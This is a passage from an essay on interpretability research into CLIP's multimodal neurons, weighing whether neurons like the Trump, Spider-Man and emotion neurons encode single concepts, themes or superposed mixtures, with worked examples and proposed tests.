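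### Photographs of people at a microphone

While labelling the images, Goh and colleagues noticed that the neuron responded more strongly to some people than to others. They tested this by searching Google Images for "X giving a speech at a microphone", where X was Trump or one of ten other people. They removed photographs that didn't clearly show the person's face and took the median activation for each person.

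The chart lists the people, apparently in order of response, as Trump, Pence, Bannon, Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz, Barack Obama, Hitler, Steve Jobs, Jeff Bezos, Martin Luther King Jr and Nelson Mandela. If the order of the ten people after Trump were random, Pence and Bannon would have about a 2% chance (1 in 45) of taking the first two places. Clinton, Trump's opponent in the 2016 election, comes ahead of Cruz, a Republican senator, which suggests that the relevant association is being discussed together with Trump, whichever side someone is on.

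The search keeps the pose and setting roughly constant, so hats and rallies are less likely to explain the differences. But the photographs may still contain text. Politicians often speak behind a lectern with a campaign sign on it, and a photograph of Pence from 2016 could easily include the word "Trump", which CLIP can read. Goh and colleagues describe excluding photographs only on the basis of how visible the face was. Repeating the experiment with photographs cropped to the face would show how much of the response to Pence comes from Pence himself.

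The weak responses could also be a sign of uncertainty. In the 2024 podcast, Olah explained that when a car detector fires more strongly, researchers usually take the model to be more confident that a car is present. Perhaps the Trump neuron responds weakly to Pence because CLIP assigns a small probability to Trump. This can't be the probability that Trump is in the picture, because a clear photograph of Pence's face shows someone else, but it could be the probability that the caption mentions Trump, since captions about Pence often do. In that case, the neuron is tracking what people write about together with Trump, which is very close to the thematic view.

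### Negative responses

The neuron's activation falls well below zero for some images and is most negative for musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, video games such as Fortnite, civil rights activists such as King, and LGBT symbols such as rainbow flags.

The responses to images about black and gay rights surprised Goh and colleagues, but only four of the labelled images were in that category. They therefore searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each without first looking at the activations. These images reliably produced values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Specific symbols had the largest effect. Rainbow flags and photographs of King were consistently at −4 or below, while a picture of several black teenagers raising their fists produced −2.5. Twenty images is a small sample, but this is the most careful test of any single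 claim about the neuron because the researchers chose the search terms before they saw the results.

A simple Trump detector wouldn't have to distinguish King from an empty beach, because neither is Trump. The negative responses therefore count against the narrowest single-concept view, but they don't clearly support the topic-feature view either. Goh and colleagues say that CLIP's neurons tend to be most inhibited by things that are their opposites in a very abstract way. In an ordinary word embedding, though, opposites are often close together because people discuss them in the same contexts, as with "Jesus" and "Satan" in the text-only model. Political opposition isn't a good explanation either, because we would then expect Clinton to be near the bottom of the chart. It's also hard to say how Fortnite is the opposite of Trump.

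The negative values also affect CLIP less than their sizes suggest, because the rectifier sets both a rainbow flag's −5 and a beach's −0.1 to zero. The inhibition can make a difference when the same part of an image also contains something that excites the neuron, such as Trump's face next to a rainbow flag.

### Spider-Man and spiders

The Spider-Man neuron responds to Spider-Man, his secret identity Peter Parker, real spiders, the written word "spider" and spider-themed icons. It also responds to images, drawings and text about other heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man films and comics.

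The neuron's response to the other characters is good evidence that it tracks a theme. The villains share a story with Peter Parker, but they don't look like spiders or have "spider" in their names, so neither appearance nor spelling explains why the neuron responds to them.

The spiders are harder to classify. They could belong to a single Spider-Man theme, since he got his powers from a spider bite and wears a spider on his chest, so spiders are associated with him much as hats are with Trump. But most photographs of garden spiders have nothing to do with comics, and people who caption them rarely mention the Green Goblin. The neuron may instead respond to two concepts, a franchise and an animal, joined by the word "spider". CLIP seems to make connections of this kind. Goh and colleagues found an angel neuron that also responds to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map, although California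 has no particular connection with angels apart from the city's name.

The strength of the responses could help to settle the question. On the thematic view, pictures of Mary Jane Watson, Peter Parker's girlfriend, should activate the neuron more strongly than pictures of garden spiders, because she is much more closely connected with Spider-Man. If the animal is a separate concept, the neuron should respond to real spiders regardless of their connection with the hero, and probably also to cobwebs and to the word "tarantula". Goh and colleagues include both spiders and the costumed hero among their examples of photographs that activate the neuron, so the response to spiders may well be strong. But they don't give a comparison like the one for Trump, and the published examples are compatible with either explanation.

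### How far a theme can stretch

Goh and colleagues report that the Hitler neuron responds to his face and body, Nazi symbols, relevant historical documents and German food. The single-concept view can explain the response to swastikas by treating them as symbols of Hitler, just as a cross can be a symbol of Jesus for the Jesus Christ neuron, which responds to crosses and crowns of thorns. German food is neither a picture nor a symbol of Hitler, so the neuron's response to it favours the thematic view.

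A theme can be very loose. German food is associated with Germany, and Germany with Hitler, but few people would name German food as something they associate with Hitler. If we allow connections through intermediate steps, a theme soon includes almost everything. If every subject had 50 close associates, with no overlap, 2,500 subjects would be two steps away and 125,000 would be three steps away.

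In the geometric model, two vectors that are each similar to a third may not be similar to each other. Germany's vector could be 45 degrees from both Hitler's and German food's, a cosine of about 0.71, while those two were at right angles, with a cosine of zero. So someone who takes the topic-feature view literally can't explain the response to German food just by citing their shared association with Germany. They would have to show that CLIP's vectors for Hitler and German food are similar, or that the neuron's preferred direction lies between them.

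The *Friends* neuron presents a similar difficulty. Goh and colleagues found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for *Friends* that fires for her. Someone who tested this neuron only with Aniston's photographs and name could easily have called it an Aniston neuron. The label "Friends" seems better, but it changes the thematic view. Goh and colleagues describe a person neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. In the *Friends* neuron, the tallest peak is a television programme, and Aniston is one of the associations around it. Some themes have no central person or object. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) reports that Ghiasi and colleagues found CLIP features for death and for music, which responded to images with no visual similarity.

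The thematic view puts few limits on what a theme centres on or how far it extends, so it is easy to adjust after the fact. For example, Goh and colleagues combined the neurons that respond to Russia on a map and found that the combination responded strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that American white nationalists have adopted. They suggested that the combination represents "Russia as understood by the US", since Russia had allegedly promoted the symbol. This may be correct, but they proposed it after seeing the response, so it has the same weakness as redefining a single concept to fit an unexpected result.

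### Checking associations independently

Supporters of the thematic view can reply that it predicts the order of the responses as well as their existence. If Pence activates the Trump neuron more than Obama does, and Obama more than Mandela, that order should match how closely each person is associated with Trump, judged independently of the neuron. The prediction would fail if, for example, Bezos produced a stronger response than Pence.

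Goh and colleagues checked this only informally. They were struck by how well the response to each person "tracks an informal intuition" about how closely people are associated, but they report no ratings from other people and no numerical measure of association.

Researchers have done this more rigorously for human cells. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) asked patients to rate how strongly they associated pictures with each other, and also computed a score from how often web searches found two subjects together. When a neuron responded to several pictures, pairs of those pictures had higher association scores than other pairs, and neither visual similarity nor familiarity explained the difference.

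The human results don't support every part of the thematic view of CLIP, however. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) reports that human cells respond in an almost all-or-nothing way, but the landscape description implies that weaker associates produce weaker responses. When two pictures of the same person activated a cell, response strength differed significantly in 20% of pairs. When the two pictures showed different people, it differed significantly in 14% of pairs, and the difference between the two percentages wasn't significant. So a human cell that responds to two associated people seems to respond about equally to both, whereas the Trump neuron responds much more strongly to Trump than to Pence.

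A similar test for CLIP would be inexpensive. Researchers could score a few hundred public figures by how often their names appear in captions that also mention Trump, adjusting for how famous each person is. Before measuring any activations, they would set the score below which the thematic view predicts no response. They could then show the model cropped photographs of the figures' faces, including some who look like Trump but have no connection with him. If lookalikes with low scores activated the Trump neuron more than Pence did, its weaker responses would depend on appearance and not on association. The same method would work for the Hitler neuron, with German food as one of the items to score in advance.

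## The view that the neurons mix unrelated concepts

The CLIP neuron that responds to waste containers also responds to necklaces. A necklace does not depict rubbish, and people rarely mention jewellery when they caption a photograph of a bin, so neither a single concept nor a theme explains this response well. A third view is that the neuron mixes two unrelated concepts.

On this view, concepts correspond to directions. A layer with n neurons produces n activations for each picture, which we can treat as a point in a space with n axes. Each neuron is one axis, and a direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 of one plus 0.6 of another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature (a property of the input that the network represents) has its own direction W, and the layer's activations are the sum

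x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where each x is the strength of a feature in the current input. A neuron that stands for one concept is the special case in which that concept's direction lies along one axis and no other concept's direction has any component along it.

Some directions in CLIP's activation space seem to have meanings. Goh and colleagues did arithmetic with a layer's activations for pictures of words. In some cases "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", but they first had to mask the neurons that track spelling. This arithmetic doesn't require a dedicated neuron for royalty or gender.

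But the axes aren't arbitrary either. In a word embedding, we could rotate all the vectors and undo the rotation at the next step without changing the model's behaviour, so we have no reason to expect any one axis to mean anything. In CLIP's last convolutional layer, a rectifier acts on each neuron separately, and a rotation would change which values it sets to zero. Elhage and colleagues think this encourages features to line up with neurons, while a shortage of neurons discourages it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes an earlier remark that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

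### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition is the storing of more features than there are neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions. A small invented example shows how it works. A layer has two neurons, A and B, and the network needs to recognise umbrellas, lighthouses and banjos. Umbrellas activate A, lighthouses activate B, and banjos activate both. The next layer can then recover all three:

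- umbrella = max(0, A − B)
- lighthouse = max(0, B − A)
- banjo = max(0, A + B − 1)

| Picture | A | B | Umbrella | Lighthouse | Banjo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighthouse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Banjo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Umbrella and lighthouse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose earlier layers have already linked photographs, drawings and printed words, so that every form of an umbrella produces A = 1 and B = 0, and every form of a banjo produces A = 1 and B = 1. Neuron A then responds equally strongly to umbrellas and banjos in all three forms. If the two are equally common, umbrellas cause only half of its firings. The network can still use neuron B to tell the two objects apart.

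The last row of the table shows the drawback of sharing, which is that the next layer mistakes an umbrella in front of a lighthouse for a banjo. If each of the three things appears independently in 1 in 1,000 pictures, an umbrella and a lighthouse appear together in about one picture in a million. A network that ignored banjos to avoid this mistake would miss about a thousand banjos in the same million pictures. If each thing appeared in half of all pictures, umbrellas and lighthouses would appear together in a quarter of them, and sharing would cause too many mistakes to be worthwhile.

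Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

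Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features we should expect to share. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity equals 1 if its direction doesn't overlap with any other feature's, and it falls as the overlap grows. In the example, umbrellas and lighthouses have a capacity of 1/2 each and banjos have 2/3, out of a total of 2 for the two neurons. Training a network amounts to dividing this total among the features. In the simplified model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed, a feature gets a whole dimension to itself if its importance to the task is above some threshold λ, nothing if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1), and a partial share if it is in between.

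The quantity k is the kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually absent and occasionally strong. At k = 3 the two limits are equal, so no features share. For a feature that appears in 1 in 1,000 inputs, always with the same strength but with either sign, k is 1,000 and the sharing range is from about λ/500 to λ.

If CLIP works similarly, it should have some neurons that respond to a single concept and others that mix unrelated ones. Donald Trump may matter enough for matching images with captions that he has his own neuron in every model, while rarer subjects share neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. But Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks.

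A neuron can respond to unrelated features without superposition. Scherlis and colleagues point out that two features can have perpendicular directions that both lie at an angle to the two neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. So the response to necklaces doesn't show that CLIP had more features than neurons, but it still counts against selectivity.

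### An invariant neuron is already a union of detectors

A photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider" look nothing alike, so a neuron that responds to both must depend, directly or through earlier layers, on at least two detectors, one for the animal's appearance and one for a string of letters. The neuron fires if either detector does, which makes it a logical OR. A neuron that responds to umbrellas and banjos would have the same structure. CLIP could therefore produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated concepts, through the same mechanism that joins a picture to a word.

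Goh and colleagues use a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cars and to the heads of cats to explain how they tell whether a neuron mixes unrelated concepts. The neuron might detect something that cars and cats share, perhaps because headlights look like eyes, in which case it wouldn't really be polysemantic. Or it might respond to two separate things. They generated pictures that activated the neuron strongly and found a complete cat's head, with whiskers, in one facet and the chrome and corners of a car in another. They concluded that the neuron computes "cat or car".

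We can't apply this test unchanged to a multimodal neuron. If we generated pictures for the Spider-Man neuron, we would expect a coherent costumed figure in one facet and legible letters in another, with no visual detail in common. Nearly every multimodal neuron would be polysemantic by the standard used for cats and cars. A spider and the word "spider" differ from a cat and a car in that they share a meaning, which the pictures alone can't establish.

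Elhage and colleagues suggest defining a feature, without relying on human judgement, as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. A larger network would presumably have separate neurons for cats and cars, so "cat or car" would be a mixture. But it might also have separate neurons for photographs of spiders and for the word "spider". Under this definition, even the standard example of invariance would then be a mixture of two features. Elhage and colleagues call the definition slightly circular and say that they aren't strongly attached to it.

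Another check is to compare two concepts across the whole layer. If they share one neuron by accident, their activations on the other neurons should have little in common. Goh and colleagues did this for a neuron that responds to images of the words "Terrorism" and "Attack" and also "Islam" and "Muslim", which they regard as a sign of bias in the model. They first subtracted the average activations over 10,000 words, because the images are all black text on a white background, which makes their raw activations similar. The activations for "Terrorist" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with those for "Muslims", the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror". CLIP therefore associates these words throughout the layer, and the neuron isn't an accidental mixture. Goh and colleagues don't report this comparison for waste containers and necklaces, where a low similarity would support the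 mixture view.

### How reading can bring in a second concept

Goh and colleagues noticed that many of CLIP's polysemantic neurons have "suspicious links" between their concepts. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. The concepts have little to do with each other, but their names share letters. Goh and colleagues call these neurons conjoined because the concepts overlap superficially in one facet and extend separately into others.

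They offer three possible causes:

- Early in training, the model may have been unable to tell the words apart, and the connection survived after it learned to.
- The words may still be hard to distinguish in some conditions, such as very large type.
- Sharing a neuron between concepts with similar names may be an efficient way to pack them in, as in superposition.

The first two explanations don't involve a shortage of neurons. A conjoined neuron could begin by detecting a few letters and later come to respond to the meanings of several words that contain them.

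Goh and colleagues haven't ruled out coincidence, because any two concepts have many facets that could overlap. Suppose each concept has 20 associated words and two random words have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a noticeable resemblance. There are 400 pairs of words to compare, so the chance of at least one resemblance is about 33%, and a thorough search would find a link in about a third of accidental mixtures. The three published examples are somewhat stronger evidence than such a link, because the resemblance is between the main names, but Goh and colleagues don't say how many neurons they examined to find them.

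Researchers could easily test the spelling explanation by showing the Philadelphia neuron the printed word "philharmonic" and a photograph of an orchestra without any text. If it responded to the word but not to the orchestra, the letters would be the likely link. They could also vary the type size to see whether the neuron responds to "philharmonic" only when the word is hard to read.

If conjoined neurons are genuine, they are a problem for the argument from common meaning. A network that can't read could not connect Philadelphia with the Philippines through their spelling. But once a neuron responds to the printed name of its subject, similar-looking words can activate it too, and perhaps so can the subjects they name. So the response to written words, which supporters of the single-concept view treat as their best evidence, also creates a new way for a neuron to become polysemantic. Spelling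 can also distort automatic measures of polysemanticity.

### Following a neuron's effect to the output

The evidence so far comes from looking at what activates a neuron. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) instead examines what each neuron contributes to CLIP's output. It mainly studies ViT-B-32, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a Vision Transformer. The encoder keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch of the picture, plus a "class token" that eventually becomes the output. Attention heads copy information between tokens, while neurons process each token separately. Both add their results to the tokens.

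Two obvious ways of measuring a neuron's contribution work badly. The direct effect, which is what the neuron adds to the class token itself, is nearly the same for every picture. The indirect effect is the change in the output when researchers replace the neuron's activation with its average, but other neurons often encode the same concept and make up the difference. (So if CLIP still recognised Mike Pence with the Trump neuron switched off, other neurons might simply have compensated.)

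Gandelsman and colleagues therefore followed the path from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output, which they call its second-order effect. For a picture I, the effect is

φ(I) = Σ pᵢ(I) aᵢʰ(I) · P Wʰ w

where the sum covers every token i and every later head h. The first part depends on the picture: pᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i, and aᵢʰ is how much attention the head pays to that token when it updates the class token. The second part is fixed. The vector w is what the neuron adds to a token per unit of activation, Wʰ is the head's transformation of it, and P projects the result into the space that CLIP's images and captions share.

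Gandelsman and colleagues next reduced each neuron's effect to a single direction. Different heads can push the output in different directions, so one direction might not have been enough. They took the pictures on which a neuron had its largest effects and found the direction that captured the most variation. When they replaced every neuron's effect in a layer with a multiple of its direction plus a constant, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet barely fell. The approximation is still incomplete. In the layer for which they give figures, the direction explained 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects, compared with 11.0% for the indirect effects.

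Since the direction lies in the same space as CLIP's caption vectors, a weighted sum of texts can approximate it. The method picks texts one at a time from a large pool, such as the 30,000 most common English words, to match the direction as closely as possible. With 128 texts for each neuron, the model came close to its original accuracy. The leading words for neuron 2914 were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures on which it had the largest effects included both cars and boats.

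Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that each neuron corresponds to several, often unrelated concepts. The lists of words alone are weak evidence for this, because a sum of up to 128 texts will contain many different words even if the neuron has only one meaning. Some of the published neurons also seem to have a single theme. Neuron 4 has "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which all fit winter. One could call neuron 2914 a luxury neuron, especially since a second pool of texts, of picture descriptions, matched it with a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsement. But the same list includes the neck folds of a bullmastiff, which are harder to fit into that theme.

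They also found that a neuron's second-order effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images, and they call the effects "highly selective" because of this. In this report, "selective" means responding to a single concept. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 classes with the same number of images in each, so 2% of the images is equivalent to 20 whole classes. A neuron could respond to yachts, cabriolets and 18 other classes and still be "highly selective" in their sense.

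The most persuasive part of the study tests whether the mixtures affect CLIP's decisions. For a pair of classes such as dogs and deer, Gandelsman and colleagues found the neurons that did most to separate the two and looked for other concepts in those neurons' word lists. They used generative models to create pictures that combined one class with these concepts, and checked how often CLIP mistook a picture for the other class, excluding pictures that actually contained it. Across five pairs of classes, CLIP made this mistake on between 5.3% and 22.7% of the pictures, compared with at most 1.3% when they chose the neurons at random.

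A stray concept might instead fool CLIP because it resembles the wrong class in meaning, even if the two don't share a neuron. To test this, Gandelsman and colleagues also made pictures using the words whose vectors were closest to the difference between the two classes. These fooled CLIP 0 to 5% of the time, less often than the neuron-based pictures in all five tasks, although the difference was small for birds and frogs (5.0% against 8.0%, with a wide spread between runs). So the neurons' word lists contain information about CLIP's mistakes that similarity of meaning doesn't. But most of the pictures failed to fool the model, as we would expect if it could usually use other neurons to resolve the ambiguity.

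### Units smaller than a neuron

Neurons in a Vision Transformer differ from those in the 2021 work, which came from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied that layer in RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4. The layer's activations pass through attention heads that combine information from different parts of the picture into one output vector. Bu and Gandelsman split each neuron's contribution by attention head, which makes the output a sum over neuron-head pairs.

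The contribution of a neuron through a single attention head turned out to be simpler than the neuron's total contribution. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7% when each neuron-head pair's contribution was reduced to one direction, but fell to 66.9% when the same was done for each whole neuron. Keeping four directions per neuron raised it only to 70.0%. So a single neuron in this layer can push the output in several directions, depending on which heads pass on its activation. This doesn't prove that the neuron has several unrelated meanings, because the directions could represent different aspects of the same subject.

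At least some neurons do mix unrelated concepts. Neuron 624 has its largest effects on pictures of butterflies, but when paired with head 21, on clothing with butterflies on it. Bu and Gandelsman found several such narrower concepts for each of the six neurons they inspected closely. But neuron-head pairs can still be polysemantic. Even among the ten images with the largest effects for the butterfly-clothing pair, one doesn't fit the concept.

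To compare pairs with neurons more generally, they measured how tightly each unit's ten leading images clustered in CLIP's own representation. They report that many more pairs than neurons had tightly clustered images, but this count favours pairs because the model has 48 heads and therefore 48 times as many pairs as neurons. Splitting a neuron into narrower parts evidently helps, but those parts can still have a second meaning.

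A neuron in LLaVA's language model is clearly both invariant across modalities and polysemantic. Xu and colleagues report that it responds strongly to both doughnuts and carrots, in image and text tokens. The neuron isn't part of CLIP, and they judged it from only the 50 samples that activated it most. They also acknowledge that the number of concepts can depend on the description, since "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or one concept, aviation. Someone might similarly call the doughnut and carrot neuron a food neuron, but then it should also respond to bread and soup.

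### How many of CLIP's neurons are mixed

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and sorted them by hand. They judged 38 (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%) to be interpretable. Another 9 (18%) were polysemantic but had facets that made sense individually, and the researchers couldn't yet interpret the remaining 3 (6%).

Supporters of the other two views can fairly reply that this is far from a layer full of arbitrary mixtures. Even at the lower end of the interval, most neurons looked coherent to people who had studied them closely. The share of polysemantic neurons is less certain because the sample is small. A standard calculation for 9 out of 50 gives an interval of about 10% to 31%, or roughly 250 to 790 neurons in a layer of 2,560.

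These intervals also cover only the sampling error from choosing 50 neurons. They don't allow for mistakes in the sorting, and Goh and colleagues don't report whether different people would have sorted the neurons the same way. The mistakes could go in either direction. Elhage and colleagues note that a network might have useful features that people don't understand, and a neuron for one of these could look like a mixture. A neuron can also look coherent because the person sorting it hasn't seen its second concept.

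Goh and colleagues called neurons interpretable without testing whether each one responded to only one subject. In their preliminary analysis of these layers, they looked at generated pictures and at the images and words that activated each neuron most. Suppose a neuron's responses to banjos reach 30 standard deviations and its responses to umbrellas reach only 15. The strongest 50 images may all show banjos, and anyone who looks at them will reasonably call the neuron interpretable. So the 76% is better read as the share of neurons with a recognisable main subject than as the share with only one subject.

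The other reply is that neurons in CLIP seem more interpretable than random directions. Goh and colleagues report this as their qualitative experience and say it is consistent with earlier work. If concepts did not tend to line up with neurons, looking at a neuron would be no more informative than looking at a random combination of neurons. This is a good argument against treating neurons as arbitrary, and it fits the idea that the rectifier makes them special.

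But a neuron can be more interpretable than a random direction and still mix unrelated concepts. In the example with two neurons, the combination 0.8A + 0.6B responds to umbrellas, lighthouses and banjos, whereas A responds only to umbrellas and banjos, so A is more interpretable but still mixed. The direction A − B responds positively only to umbrellas, but a researcher is unlikely to find one like it by picking at random in a layer of 2,560 neurons. Finding it takes a systematic search, for which researchers often use sparse autoencoders.

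## Whether related responses count as one concept: the emotion neurons

No ordinary concept covers both rubbish and necklaces, so a neuron that responds to both is easy to call polysemantic. A neuron that responds to sad faces and to the word "therapy" is harder to judge. If the concept is sadness, the response to the word doesn't fit, but if the concept is mental distress, both responses do. Two people could therefore agree about all of the neuron's activations and still disagree about whether it is selective, because they have different concepts in mind.

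The disagreement is about how broadly to define the concept. In the earlier example of the "pets" neuron, one label fit everything the neuron responded to and nothing else. Emotions can rarely be labeled this precisely, because people disagree about how many there are and where one ends and the next begins. Goh and colleagues count a "creative" neuron, which responds to art studios, among CLIP's emotion neurons, partly because some published lists of emotions include "creative".

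### Happiness and surprise

Goh and colleagues report that CLIP has dozens of neurons for different emotions. As a group, these neurons respond to facial expressions and body language in people and animals, and to drawings and written words. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy". Its response to both images and words is good evidence of invariance, but does not show whether the neuron's concept is happiness or smiling.

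The researchers also searched for the captions that best match a given neuron, by repeatedly altering text and keeping the changes that raised its score. They published three of these captions for the happiness neuron, and all three mention a smile. The neuron's response to "joy" seems to support the label "happiness", since the printed word doesn't show a smile. But people often write "joy" under photographs of smiling faces, so a smile neuron might respond to it too. Photographs of people hugging with their faces turned away would help to show whether "happiness" or "smile" is the better label.

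The surprise neuron responds to a face even when something covers most of it, and also to the phrases "OMG!" and "WTF". People write "OMG!" about both engagements and car crashes, so the neuron's concept could be surprise, shock or any strong feeling.

Some neurons are narrower, such as one that responds most to peace signs and "duckface", the exaggerated pout people make in selfies. Goh and colleagues also caution that all these neurons respond to cues that needn't match what anyone in the picture feels. If a happiness neuron fires for a forced smile, whether we count this as an error again depends on whether we define the concept as the feeling or the expression.

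### The "mental illness" neuron

Goh and colleagues call one neuron a "mental illness" neuron. It responds to written words for negative states of mind ("depression", "anxiety", "lonely"), words related to treatment ("therapy", "disorder", "psychology") and insults ("insane", "psycho"). It responds more weakly to pictures of drugs, faces that look sad or stressed, and the names of negative emotions.

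To check the label, they sorted images by hand, as they did for the Trump neuron. Nick Cammarata, who labelled more than 1,500 images for three neurons, couldn't see how strongly each image activated the neuron, so he couldn't adjust his labels to fit the activations. But he knew the hypothesis, because it helped determine the categories. Someone who expects a mental illness neuron will have a category for mental illness and may put doubtful images there.

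Images that produced low to middling activations mostly showed common negative emotions like sadness. The strongest activations came from images related to mental illness. Images with activations below zero showed scenes that most people would consider pleasant, including pets, travel, sport and concerts.

The label "mental illness" fits the neuron's strongest responses well but doesn't fit many of its moderate ones. As an invented example, suppose there are 50 moderate firings, at about 5 standard deviations, for every strong one, at about 25. If mental illness is the subject of 10% of the moderate firings and 95% of the strong ones, it accounts for about 12% of all firings, or about 18% when each firing is weighted by its strength. As with the Trump neuron, a label that fits the strongest images may describe only a minority of the activity.

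The description "negative states of mind" would also cover the sad faces, but it fits the word "therapy" less well and doesn't explain why clinical words produce stronger responses than an unhappy face.

The narrower label could still fit, because a neuron for mental illness should respond strongly to the printed word "depression" and only a little to a sad face, which is much weaker evidence that a caption will mention depression. Goh and colleagues suggest something similar for a neuron that responds to East Africa. Its strongest activations are for flags and country names, but its moderate ones seem to be mostly about ethnicity, perhaps because ethnicity is visible in any picture of a person and is only weak evidence of a region.

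This explanation is testable. A picture of a child crying over a dropped ice cream shows plenty of sadness, but the ice cream explains it, and nobody would caption it with a diagnosis. If the moderate responses reflect evidence of mental illness, the neuron should respond less to this picture than to an equally sad face with no explanation. If they reflect sadness itself, the two responses should be similar. (A footballer crying after a defeat would be a poor choice, because sport already lowers the activation.)

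### What the model uses these neurons for

The discussion so far covers only what makes a neuron fire, not how the model uses its activation. Even if a neuron fired only for jails, CLIP could still use it to recognise a feeling.

Goh and colleagues investigated this by working backwards from captions. CLIP's score for an image and a caption is approximately

score ≈ xᵀ W t / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

where x lists the activations of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, t is the caption's vector, and W is a fixed matrix. The approximation leaves out how the model weighs different parts of the picture. For a fixed caption, W t is a list of weights, one for each neuron. A neuron with a large positive weight raises the caption's score whenever it fires, and one with a negative weight lowers it.

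They computed these weights for many emotion words, using prompts such as "I am feeling bored" and "a photo of me with a bored expression on my face". They then used a sparse regression, a statistical method that favours short answers, to find the few neurons whose weights best distinguish one emotion word from the others. Finally, they removed by hand the neurons that respond to short sequences of text. Some of the results were:

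| Emotion word | Image neurons |
|---|---|
| bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| surprised | celebration + shock |
| jealous | success + grumpy |
| intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| inquisitive | question mark + shock |

English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, and combinations of neurons let the model tell the words apart. The shock neuron is probably the surprise neuron under another name, since one of the captions found for it begins with "omg!". If so, its activation alone isn't enough for the word "surprised", whose entry also requires something festive, and "shock" may be the better label.

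Other neurons help represent an emotion as a secondary role. One neuron responds mainly to jail and incarceration but also contributes to "persecuted". Its main subject is fairly clear, because the captions that best match it are about inmates and correctional facilities. A neuron that responds most to question marks contributes to "curious", and the "mental illness" neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". Some contributions look like the result of biases in the training data. For example, a neuron for overweight people contributes to "confident".

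Contributing to both "bored" and "jealous" does not make the grumpy neuron polysemantic. If it fires only for grumpiness, in faces and in writing, it is perfectly selective, and it contributes to both words because grumpiness is part of both emotions. Any model that builds many meanings from a smaller set of parts has to reuse the parts. Evidence that the neuron is polysemantic would have to show that unrelated things make it fire, and a list of captions that use it doesn't show this.

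Conversely, a neuron that contributes to only one emotion word might still fire for necklaces. A neuron may also fire without having much effect. Gandelsman and colleagues traced neurons' effects through later attention heads in another version of CLIP and found that only neurons in the late layers had significant effects of this kind.

*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division of roles in a model that writes descriptions of pictures. The researchers, who studied mainly Qwen3-VL-4B, used an image generator to make neutral versions of emotional photographs, then looked for the parts of the model that accounted for the difference. The neurons that contributed to anger encoded situations that might provoke it, such as "killing", in the middle layers and the state itself, such as "angry", in deeper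 layers. A "killing" neuron can therefore help to represent anger without encoding anger itself, much as CLIP's jail neuron helps to represent persecution.

To test these roles, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by 1.5. The model's score on one emotion benchmark rose from 53.9 to 59.1, while amplifying the same number of random neurons raised it to 55.0. This is evidence about whether the model uses the selected neurons. It doesn't test their invariance, because the emotional input was always a picture, or their selectivity, because the researchers didn't check what else activates them.

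### Emotion directions in text and pictures

Two other studies from 2026 come closer to testing these properties. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, examined three models that accept both pictures and text. They looked for directions in each model's internal activations that represent anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over many examples, subtracted the average for all six emotions, and removed the main directions of variation among neutral examples. They did this separately for written stories, photographs of faces, and generated portraits and scenes.

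Comparing stories with pictures tests invariance across modalities. Within a model, the story and picture directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, or an angle of roughly 72 to 81 degrees. Unrelated directions in spaces this large would be nearly perpendicular, so the two are related but far from identical.

The relationships among the emotions carried over better from stories to pictures. Xing and colleagues found a rotation that lined up five of the story directions with their picture counterparts, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four picture sources, the similarity between the sixth pair was 0.29 to 0.53. Adding a story direction while a model processed a photograph of a face also made the model more likely to answer with the corresponding emotion. Directions taken from pictures were about as effective.

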